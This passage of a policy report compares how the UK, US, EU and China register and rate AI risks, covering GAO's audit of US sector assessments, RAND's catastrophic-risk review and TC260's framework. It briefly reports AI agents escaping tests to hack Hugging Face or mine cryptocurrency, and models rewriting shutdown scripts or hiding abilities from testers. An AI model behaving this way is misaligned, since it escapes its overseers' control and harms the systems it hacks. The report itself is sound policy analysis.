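The missing categories could affect how many times the register lists a risk. In the 2024 paper, DSIT divided AI risks into societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks. Misuse and autonomy describe how harm arises, while the four areas that Jarvis listed describe what it affects. An AI-assisted attack on a port would be a misuse risk under DSIT's scheme, but it could come under national security, defence and the economy on Jarvis's list, so officials who sorted risks by area might record it three times.

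The test for inclusion is just as unclear. When an MP asked for the criteria in February 2024, Bhatti listed factors that affect many risks, including model capabilities, adoption and how developers release their models, as Parallel Parliament records. These factors help an assessor estimate a risk but do not set a threshold for including it. Wider adoption, for example, makes both a biased recruitment tool and a faulty power station controller more dangerous, but an official still has to decide whether either is serious enough for a national list. A register of the full spectrum of AI risks may have a much lower threshold than the National Risk Register, in which case only a few of the AI register's entries would belong in the NSRA.

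### A register without its department

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and the centre of government gained a new AI Taskforce. Work on online misinformation went to the expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The fact sheet does not mention the Central AI Risk Function or the register. They may well have moved to the Cabinet Office with AI strategy. The Cabinet Office also runs the NSRA, so this would make it easier to connect the register to the NSRA.

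The break-up also raises the question of who acts on the risks. In February 2024 an MP asked whether DSIT set itself a deadline for acting once a risk entered the register. In the reply on Parallel Parliament, Bhatti gave no deadline and said that in many cases DSIT was not the risk owner. The department did accept responsibility for measures that would reduce many AI risks at once, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament, and those measures now need a new owner.

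In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop calls AI "an expansive and ill-defined policy area" that DSIT could consider as a whole. Dunlop expects coordination to be harder now that three departments share DSIT's work, but accepts that DSIT struggled at first to influence the rest of government and that a Cabinet Office team might find this easier.

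Parliamentary committees have had to ask for assessments one incident at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask how the government had assessed the implications and what companies were required to report (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A published register could at least have shown whether officials had expected an incident of that kind. Three days after Onwurah's letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director because the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

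In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a third committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a single AI regulator and a new law that sorts AI systems by level of risk. Such a law would determine which rules apply to a product, not estimate how likely a national emergency is. The government missed the deadline for its response and has made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

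Better evidence for the register may come from incident reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had earlier warned that DSIT lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. The centre argues that a reporting system would help the Central AI Risk Function assess risks (ITPro, *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*). In October 2026 Narayan, by then minister for AI, announced plans for identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the government had only promised to consider the idea. She also warned that the duty to report might apply only to operators of essential services, not to AI companies (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

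A risk's rating could change a great deal depending on who has to report near misses. Suppose ten near misses happen each year, and experts think one in fifty such incidents would turn into a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 18%. If half the near misses happen inside AI companies that do not have to report them, officials will count five and estimate the chance at under 10%.

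On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A committee of ministers from several departments could settle disputes over who owns a risk. Burnham also wants other countries to agree on four principles for AI safety. One of them, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that governments and the public should learn about the risks. He will find it harder to press AI companies to disclose what they know while his government keeps its AI Risk Register private.

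### Health risks and Irish public bodies

Other agencies have published risk assessments that cover a single field. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first health security risk assessment in June 2026. Before that, it had no overall comparison of the threats it deals with. The assessment looks five years ahead and adds detail to the health entries in the National Risk Register. For each risk, the agency describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, assesses its likelihood and its impact on health care, the economy and society, and sets out a response plan.

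The scenarios are specific enough to use. In one, a new strain of influenza causes symptoms in more than half of the UK population over two years, and 4% of those people need hospital care. With a population of about 69 million, that is roughly 1.4 million patients, which a health planner can compare with the number of beds. In a much smaller scenario, mosquitoes become established in London and the south coast ports and cause the UK's first locally caught cases of dengue.

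UKHSA also explains how antimicrobial resistance will affect the harm from several other health risks, and an AI register could treat the spread of AI similarly. But health officials have the advantage of long records of past outbreaks, and most of their scenarios would be of little use to an attacker.

The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from the Irish cyber agency NCSC-IE, is closer in subject to the AI register. It covers the use of AI in Irish public bodies. The agency reviewed the literature, surveyed public organisations and interviewed some of their staff. It then listed what an attacker might target, such as personal data, passwords and AI agents, and wrote scenarios for the stages of an AI system's life from design to retirement.

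In one scenario, a criminal takes over the AI agents a public body uses to process tax filings. The agents bypass the fraud checks and issue false refunds on a large scale. In another, a disgruntled employee of an electricity operator changes the usage data an AI system relies on, and the system's bad forecasts lead to power shortages in some areas and overloads in others. The agency also describes a real case from 2025, in which developers reported that an AI agent had broken out of its test environment and begun mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

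Neither the tax scenario nor the electricity scenario includes a probability or a cost. They can help a manager decide what to protect, but a minister could not use them to decide whether tax or electricity needs more money. UKHSA's assessment is therefore the better model for rating risks, while the Irish assessment shows that a security agency can describe AI scenarios in public. NCSC-IE also disclosed that few of the organisations it surveyed had monitoring designed for AI. It reported this for the public sector as a whole, which is much less useful to an attacker than a list of the organisations without monitoring.

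### The argument over publication

In the UK government's foreword to the 2023 *National Risk Register*, the minister wrote that "we need to be more open than ever about the risks we face". The government has given no reason in its written answers for treating AI differently, so the case for secrecy has to rest on the usual reasons for withholding such documents.

Outside experts could check a published register for missing scenarios and implausible ratings. This would help, but it might not be enough, since pandemic planning stayed narrowly focused on influenza until COVID-19 even though the National Risk Register was public. Ministers can also arrange some scrutiny in private. In its response to the 2023 proposals for AI regulation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended the "three lines of defence" model for the central risk function. In this model, risk owners manage risks, a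 separate team checks their work, and independent auditors check both. Auditors can find a badly supported rating, but they are less likely than a wide range of outside specialists to notice a danger nobody in government has thought of.

The value to local planners is easier to show. Suppose many councils rent the same AI service to process benefit claims, and one council could keep a manual backup for £40,000 a year. Without the backup, a long failure would cost that council £2 million. If the backup prevented the whole loss, it would be worth paying for whenever the yearly chance of failure was above 2%. The council has no good way to estimate that chance, but the failure would affect every customer at once, so a national rating would apply locally too.

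Even a coarse score would usually be enough for the council to decide. The National Risk Register scores likelihood over five years. If the chance is the same each year, a score of 3 means about 0.2% to 1% a year, and the council could save its money. A score of 5 means more than 5.6% a year, and the council should buy the backup. Only a score of 4, about 1% to 5.6% a year, would leave the decision open.

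Publishing the register would also give people common definitions. Burnham told MPs in November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The attacks may have increased that sharply, or victims and investigators may have become quicker to look for AI. A published definition and a consistent count would help outsiders begin to distinguish a rise in attacks from a change in detection.

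Security is a good reason to withhold part of the register. According to Bhatti, the criteria included how far existing measures reduce each risk and "where gaps remain". A list of those gaps would help an attacker choose a target. But an attacker gains little from learning that officials have considered a loss of control over AI. The government could group the sensitive entries and leave out details, as it does in the National Risk Register.

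The commercial objection is that a developer might stop cooperating with AISI if an entry in the register revealed test results for one of its unreleased models. Testing is voluntary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights notes, and AISI has no statutory power to require it. It has uncovered many weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed before release. Access is already fragile. The US government blocked it for a time in 2026, though AISI had resumed testing by October. Officials could avoid most of this problem by describing what a type of model might do without naming the product or the test. A legal duty to submit models for testing would weaken the objection further.

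Critics of publication can also argue that a score would make a guess look like a measurement. An unprecedented event has no past frequency, and a newspaper might report a likelihood score of 3 without mentioning the uncertainty around it. But ministers who see the register in private can make the same mistake, and they can base spending decisions on it. Officials should not use a score to rank risks if it is too unreliable to publish.

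They can still publish what they know in words. In November, Burnham read MPs part of a letter from AISI and asked the institute to publish it. AISI wrote that it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The passage gives no probability, date or estimate of the harm, so it could not serve as a rating, but a reader can see the institute's judgement and how unsure it is.

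## The US infrastructure assessments that could not state the level of risk

The US government asked for assessments of AI risk across the country's infrastructure before it had a method for rating that risk. In October 2023 President Biden gave nine agencies 90 days to report how AI could endanger services such as water, electricity and banking. They produced 17 assessments, but none stated the level of risk, which US auditors define as likelihood and impact taken together.

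Biden's instruction was part of Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Each of the nine agencies is responsible for one or more of 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and works with the companies that run it. For example, the Treasury covers financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency covers water. The agencies had to send the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) an assessment for every sector, and for one subsector, by 29 January 2024 and every year after.

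### Three preliminary categories

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, coordinated the work. In late 2023 it sent the agencies a template and a preliminary set of three risk categories:

- **Attacks using AI.** Attackers use AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** Attackers manipulate an AI system that infrastructure depends on, so that it does harm.
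- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** Mistakes in planning, building or running an AI system make it malfunction or behave in ways nobody intended.

A water company could face all three. A criminal might use a language model to write an email that tricks an engineer into giving up a password, which is an attack using AI even if the company owns no AI. Someone might feed false readings to the AI system that sets the company's chemical doses. The same system might also set a dangerous dose without any attack, after a storm unlike any in its training data.

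These categories are useful because they call for different remedies: staff training for the email, protected sensors for the false readings, and better testing for the storm. But some events fall into two categories, such as when criminals use AI to find a weakness in another AI system and attack it. Others are easy to miss, such as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Design failure is the closest match for that event, because nobody was using the agents as a weapon. But the faulty system belonged to a different company from the one it harmed, so an agency that began by listing the uses of AI in its own sector would not have found the risk.

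The categories are also too broad to rate. "Attacks using AI" on the water sector could mean anything from a crude phishing email to the poisoning of a city's water supply, so each agency would first have had to define specific events.

### The audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) examined all 17 assessments. GAO drew six criteria from existing federal guidance, some of it more than a decade old, and checked them with experts inside and outside GAO, including DHS. An assessment fully met a criterion if it covered every element of it, and partly met it if it covered at least one.

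| Criterion | In CISA's 2023 template? | Fully met, of 17 | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | Yes | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | Yes | 17 | – |
| Identify potential risks, with threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | Yes, but without likelihood | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | No | 0 | 17 fell short |
| Identify responses | Yes | 16 | 1 not at all |
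| Match responses to risks | No | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

In the agencies' assessments, DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, such as forecasting demand, monitoring equipment and spotting intruders. Most of the assessments also described threats, vulnerabilities and possible harm. Only one gave any likelihoods, and it did not combine them with impact.

The agencies' responses were sensible but only loosely linked to the risks. One agency proposed testing AI systems, keeping backups and installing a switch to turn off a compromised system. Another described the risks of using AI to run communications networks and said there were several strategies for keeping networks reliable, but did not name any. A third listed defences against attacks using AI but did not match them to specific attacks.

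GAO did not name the sectors behind these findings because the assessments may contain sensitive information, so outsiders cannot tell which agency estimated likelihood, or how. The auditors also checked only whether each element was present. An agency that made up a percentage could have scored better than one that gave none, so a full score would not have shown that the estimates were sound.

### Why an impact estimate is not enough

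An agency that knows only the impact of its risks can easily rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the water agency compares two events. In the first, criminals use AI-written emails to break into a utility's billing system, which costs $4 million. In the second, a faulty AI system puts the wrong dose of chemicals into a city's water, which costs $200 million. On impact alone, the dosing failure ranks first because it costs 50 times as much.

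If the break-in has a 50% chance of happening each year and the dosing failure has a 0.5% chance, their expected losses are $2 million and $1 million a year, so the break-in is the larger risk. If the dosing failure has a 5% chance instead, its expected loss is $10 million a year and it becomes the larger risk.

The assessments still had some practical value. CISA combined them into a cross-sector analysis, which DHS used in April 2024 to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. The agencies reported that their sectors mostly used AI for work that was already partly automated, and that they expected more complex uses later. An operator can act on that information without a risk score, but DHS would have found it much harder to decide from the assessments which sector needed help first.

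### Missing guidance, short deadlines and lack of data

The agencies gave GAO several reasons for the gaps, and each explains a different part of the result.

CISA's guidance best explains the gaps in the assessments. The agencies did almost everything its template covered and little of what it left out, and most of them told the auditors they had followed it. The template had no place for likelihood, level of risk, or matching responses to risks. GAO concluded that this contributed to the gaps, but the pattern in the table supports a stronger reading, that the agencies mostly filled in the form they had. They could have done more, since the federal guide to risk assessment that GAO cites dates from 2012 and one agency did supply a likelihood. But they had 90 days and an official template, so they had little reason to add questions of their own.

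The 90-day deadline is a weaker explanation. The agencies called it a significant challenge, and they had the template for only part of that time. But a shortage of time would normally make all the work less thorough, and every agency completed the list of uses. With more time and the same template, they might only have produced longer lists.

Lack of data probably explains why likelihood was so hard to add. Most of the agencies reported having little data on AI uses and risks in their sectors. CISA officials said the technology was too new to have much history and that this might remain so. The most helpful data would be how many AI systems are in use and how often they fail. For example, if 400 water utilities used AI to set chemical doses, and each system failed seriously once in 2,000 years of operation on average, the country could expect 0.2 failures a year, or about an 18% chance of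 at least one in any given year.

An assessor can still give a range when nobody knows the failure rate. A rate of one in 20,000 years would put the yearly chance at 2%, and one in 500 would put it at 55%. That range is too wide to base a budget on, but it shows that the agency needs failure records more urgently than another list of uses.

The data problem cannot explain why the agencies failed to match responses to risks, although GAO partly blames the missing levels of risk. GAO's criterion requires only that an assessment state which risks each response should address, which can be done without knowing how likely they are. For example, a switch that turns off a compromised system addresses the same risk whether the chance of compromise is 1% or 20%. The agencies needed levels of risk for the next step, deciding which responses to fund first. The unmatched lists are therefore better evidence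 of poor guidance than of poor data.

CISA's next template, in August 2024, tends to confirm this division. With more time, officials matched responses to particular uses of AI and added percentages or rankings for some parts of the assessment, but they still did not deal fully with likelihood. A DHS framework of November 2024 covered impact but not likelihood. By then, haste could not explain the omission. The officials may not have known how to estimate the likelihood of AI incidents, in which case telling the agencies to do it would not have been enough.

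### What happened to the annual assessments

GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly fix its guidance and share it with all nine agencies. DHS agreed and promised to finish by 31 March 2025. The agencies were already working towards a second round of assessments, due by the end of January.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the requirement for a separate AI assessment each year. GAO's update on its recommendation does not report whether the agencies completed the second round. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, so they can include AI in those assessments if they choose.

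The recommendation was still open in February 2026, and DHS had moved its completion date to 31 March 2027. DHS said it had paused the April 2024 national infrastructure policy, under which CISA coordinates the agencies, during a government review. Officials did not expect final guidance from that review until June 2026, and said agencies would then need time to plan. Even if DHS meets the new date, the recommended guidance will arrive more than three years after the assessments that showed the need for it.

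Trump ordered the review in March 2025 in the White House order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which also called for a US National Risk Register within 240 days, by mid-November 2025. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, officials were to use the register to identify, describe and measure risks to critical infrastructure. The White House has since released a national resilience strategy. Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026) describes a shift from preparing for every possible threat towards spending on the most significant ones.

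This approach depends more on knowing the level of each risk than the old one did, because officials have to identify the largest risks instead of preparing for everything on a list. If they built the AI part of the register from the 2024 assessments, they would have many uses of AI and many responses but almost no likelihoods, and AI could drop out of the priorities because nobody had measured its risks.

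Officials may also find it harder to get the missing data, much of which belongs to private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration abolished the legal framework for confidential talks between government and infrastructure companies, though a replacement was under consideration in early 2026. A utility that has had a near miss with an AI system has good reason not to tell the government about it if its account might become public.

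### What the June 2026 order measures

On 2 June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations, but does not revive the sector assessments. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system.

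The test therefore measures capability but not intent or vulnerability, the other two factors in the British method for rating attacks. Suppose two models get the same score, but only five vetted companies can use one, while anyone can download the other. The second is much more likely to be used in an attack on a power station. The score also doesn't measure how long an attack would cut the power.

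Trump also ordered a clearinghouse in which government and industry find and repair weaknesses in software. This could supply evidence about vulnerability, if it has enough money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the work, did not specifically request 2027 funding for it.

The new test deals mainly with attacks using AI, one of CISA's three risk categories. The order therefore gives the government a better way to assess that category but leaves the other two roughly unchanged. The test has little to do with failures of design or implementation, because a model that is bad at hacking can still choose the wrong chemical dose. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, including whether systems act in line with human values, to protecting AI and infrastructure from outside threats.

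Outsiders will also have difficulty finding out whether the instrument works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline for the testing framework but would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

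Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. The objection is serious because the public learned only through an audit of all 17 sector assessments that 16 included no estimate of likelihood. The auditors published the faults without revealing which sectors had them, and they could report on a classified test in a similar way.

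The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, makes a more limited proposal. It points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Liu would use federally funded research centres as independent assessors and leave the final decision with the government. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. The extra step would take time, though, and the government has only 30 days with each model.

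On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and risk reviews. On the same day, Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under the new usage, the term also covers the software that sets a water company's chemical doses, which existing laws still call AI. Anyone who compares federal risk assessments from before and after the change will have to check what each term covers.

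A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, within 120 days of its announcement. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The audits could record how often models gain access to systems they should not reach. If the companies share those records, the nine agencies would have some of the information they lacked.

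### AI beside volcanoes and nuclear war

While the agencies were assessing sectors, another part of DHS was trying to assess AI alongside other catastrophic risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back or end civilisation within the next 30 years. They gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published research on six hazards, including AI.

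| Hazard | Likelihood, as Willis and colleagues put it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record |
| Asteroid or comet | From once in 100 years (a city destroyed) to once in 10 million (global devastation) | Geological record and astronomy |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
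| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term here, meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The entry for AI gives no range. The range for nuclear war is so wide that it is hardly more informative, but it does show how far apart the estimates are.

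The researchers described the magnitude of AI risk by its effect on other dangers. They argued that AI has no physical force of its own, unlike an asteroid or a bomb, and works "like pouring gas on a fire". It could help someone design a pathogen, or give a military commander a false warning of a nuclear attack. In infrastructure, attackers might send customers fake discount offers that push electricity use into the busiest hours and cause widespread power cuts. The researchers listed AI risk as increasing over the next decade but did not estimate the size of the increase, and they wrote that uncertainty made the change difficult to determine with any confidence.

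Someone who accepts this view can still attach numbers to it. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 0.1% a year and AI doubles it to 0.2%. Over 30 years, the chance rises from 3.0% to 5.8%. That increase of nearly 3 percentage points is about fourteen times the chance of a supervolcano eruption in the same period. The pandemic figures are invented, and a pandemic and an eruption would do different kinds of harm, but the example shows that a hazard with a precise figure can easily be smaller than one with none.

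Willis and colleagues chose not to make probability estimates their main product. They argue that because AI has no record of past catastrophes, they would have little confidence in a probability from any source, including a structured survey of experts. They also thought that comparing such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. They drew a chart that sorts hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is, instead of a likelihood-impact matrix. They placed advanced AI whose goals conflict with people's goals among the global hazards with poor evidence.

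They did report what surveys had found. In 2022, the median answer among 559 machine learning researchers was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity, such as extinction. A survey in 2016 also gave 5%, and a similar one in 2019 gave 2%. In another study, 80 participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, though only 32 of them had expertise in AI and many had a background in studying existential risk. The figures are close, but they come from different questions, since "long-run" has no end date and a catastrophe need not be as bad as extinction.

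Judged by GAO's criteria, RAND's assessment would have the same gap as the sector assessments, since it did not give AI a level of risk either. But RAND's researchers explained why they gave no number and rated the quality of their evidence, so a reader can judge the decision, whereas sixteen of the sector assessments simply lacked the figure. RAND's reasons are also much stronger for the end of civilisation than for a fault at a water company, because such faults might happen many times in similar systems and each one would improve the next estimate.

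The RAND assessment is least convincing on what to do after an AI catastrophe. Its response and recovery measures include food stockpiles for nuclear war and faster medical treatments for pandemics, but the entry for AI is "not applicable" because the possible pathways are too uncertain. Yet if AI mainly worsens other dangers, the plans for those dangers still apply. The researchers also recommend that people keep the ability to modify or roll back AI systems, and an emergency team would need that ability too.

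Some of the assessment quickly became dated. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take over from humans in the next 30 years, and described takeover scenarios as thought exercises without an empirical basis. The Hugging Face attack was far from a takeover, but it is empirical evidence about an early step towards one.

The Act also requires DHS and FEMA to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the federal government's emergency plans, test it in a national exercise and revise it afterwards. It is not clear whether they have done so. In later work for RAND, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which legal and policy measures would most reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe. Experts can answer that without agreeing on the probability, because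 a measure that halves the risk is better than one that cuts it by a tenth whether the risk is 1% or 20%. The government would still need at least a rough estimate of the risk to decide how much either measure was worth.

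## How the European Union and China classify AI risk

The American agencies sorted AI risks into three broad categories but had no agreed way to rate the risks in each. European and Chinese officials have published much longer classifications that grade risks as well as categorize them. EU legislators wanted to settle which legal duties apply to which AI products, and Chinese standards officials wanted to tell developers and users what can go wrong and how to prevent it. Unlike a national risk register, neither scheme was written to compare AI with floods or pandemics, and neither gives the likelihood and impact of a defined event.

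### Europe's tiers for uses of AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as a risk register does (text reproduced on Future of Life Institute, *Article 3*). But the Act mostly sorts AI by use, without calculating probability or severity. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes four tiers.

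| Tier | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High risk | Medical diagnosis, hiring, running critical infrastructure | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and checks before sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | Little or nothing |

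A system's tier is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Two diagnostic systems are both high-risk even if one makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in a thousand and the other with one in a million. Their makers have to estimate those rates, but only after the law has put both systems in the same tier. A spam filter stays in the lowest tier even if every council in a country installs it and a bad update makes it delete flood warnings.

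Politics also affects when the duties attached to each tier apply. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the law delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Hiring software is still officially high-risk, but its makers have more time to prepare.

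The same law banned two more practices: making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and making child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). An app that makes fake nude pictures changes tier on that date, even though the harm it does stays the same. The ban also covers an ordinary image tool if it predictably produces such pictures and lacks reasonable safeguards, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The predictability condition is one of the few places where the tier depends on something like likelihood.

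The amendment did not change the Act's definition of risk or its scope. The Act still does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not affect member states' national security powers. An EU government that wants to know how AI could endanger the country has to assess this itself.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The four tiers work for a product with one purpose but badly for a large language model, because the same model can sort job applications, write spam and explain how viruses spread. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk".

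A systemic risk has to meet three conditions. It must come specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the reach of the models or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely as other companies build products on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the standard rises as models improve. A leading model from 2024 could help a criminal as much now as it could then, but it would fall well short of today's standard.

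Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, not to the systems that companies build on them. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
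- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks in their own models. For each one, they write scenarios, test the model and estimate the risk. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria they specify themselves, and whether to go ahead with the model. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out these commitments.

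The usual method is to define risk tiers by what the model can do. The Code requires measurable tiers but does not set the boundaries between them. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a template with a section on risk tiers that has placeholders for companies to fill in. The Code also allows different forms of risk estimate, such as a word like "moderate", a cell in a matrix or a range of percentages.

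Two companies can therefore follow the Code, test the same model correctly, and still rate it differently. Suppose 10 out of 100 people without scientific training produce a workable plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure on their own, and 25 out of another 100 do so with the model's help. A company that puts a model in its "critical" tier if it at least doubles the success rate would rate this model critical. A company that reserves that tier for models that enable half of the novices to succeed would not rate it critical.

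One reason to let companies choose is that nobody yet knows which test best predicts a real attack. Another is that a threshold fixed by law in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. Signatories also have to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before they put the model on the market. The AI Office can therefore check the test results as well as the tier, and a result such as 25 successes out of 100 can be compared across companies. Outsiders see less, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

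### China's three families of risk

China's main classification of AI risk comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The current edition is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

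It has three families of risk, according to where the harm starts.

| Family | Where the harm starts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in the model, algorithm, data or computing equipment | Invented answers, poisoned training data, a model that refuses to shut down |
| Application | Mistakes, misuse or malice when people use AI | Hijacked AI agents, robots that injure people, automated cyber attacks |
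| Derivative | Wider effects on society and the environment | Disrupted employment, damage to ethical norms, AI that escapes human control |

Version 2.0 introduced the derivative family in 2025. The main addition in version 3.0 is separate treatment for AI agents and for robots. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that the reason is that an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world. 杭州网 reproduced the interview in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

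This is the most useful part of the scheme for anyone writing a register. TC260 describes reports of models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and hacked real systems to get a better score. An event like the Hugging Face attack didn't fit well in any of the American categories, but it fits two in the Chinese framework. A model that breaks the rules to finish a task is an inherent risk, and an agent that starts a cyber attack in pursuit of a legitimate task is an application risk. A register with a separate entry for each risk would count the same attack twice.

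The list is also much broader than most Western ones. Among the inherent risks, TC260 includes countries using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off the supply of chips and software. A chip embargo can interrupt an AI service, but it is a foreign government's decision and has little in common with a flaw in an algorithm. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an analysis from the South Korean news site OhmyNews, finds other entries that American documents lack, including threats to state ideology and the loss of cultural diversity. British officials might not consider many of these to be risks, but if they did, they would call them chronic risks.

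### Grades, standards and a company's own levels

Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes. In version 3.0, the grade depends on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. OhmyNews reports five grades, with more detailed rules to follow for each industry.

The Chinese grade combines factors that the EU treats separately. The application scenario roughly corresponds to the EU's tiers for uses, while intelligence and scale are closer to the capabilities and reach in its definition of systemic risk. Scale also captures exposure, which the EU's tiers for uses mostly ignore. If a faulty drug-dosing system spreads from one clinic to every hospital, its Chinese grade can rise, but its EU tier stays the same because it was high-risk from the start. None of the three Chinese factors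 is a probability, so a widely used system in a sensitive setting gets a high grade even if it almost never fails.

The framework is non-binding, but companies have good reason to follow it because regulators can use it to measure them, like a ruler, as Wen put it. Some parts are becoming firmer. China has issued a technical standard for the identity of AI agents, and officials are drafting a mandatory one for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In a May 2026 policy, China already tells developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents.

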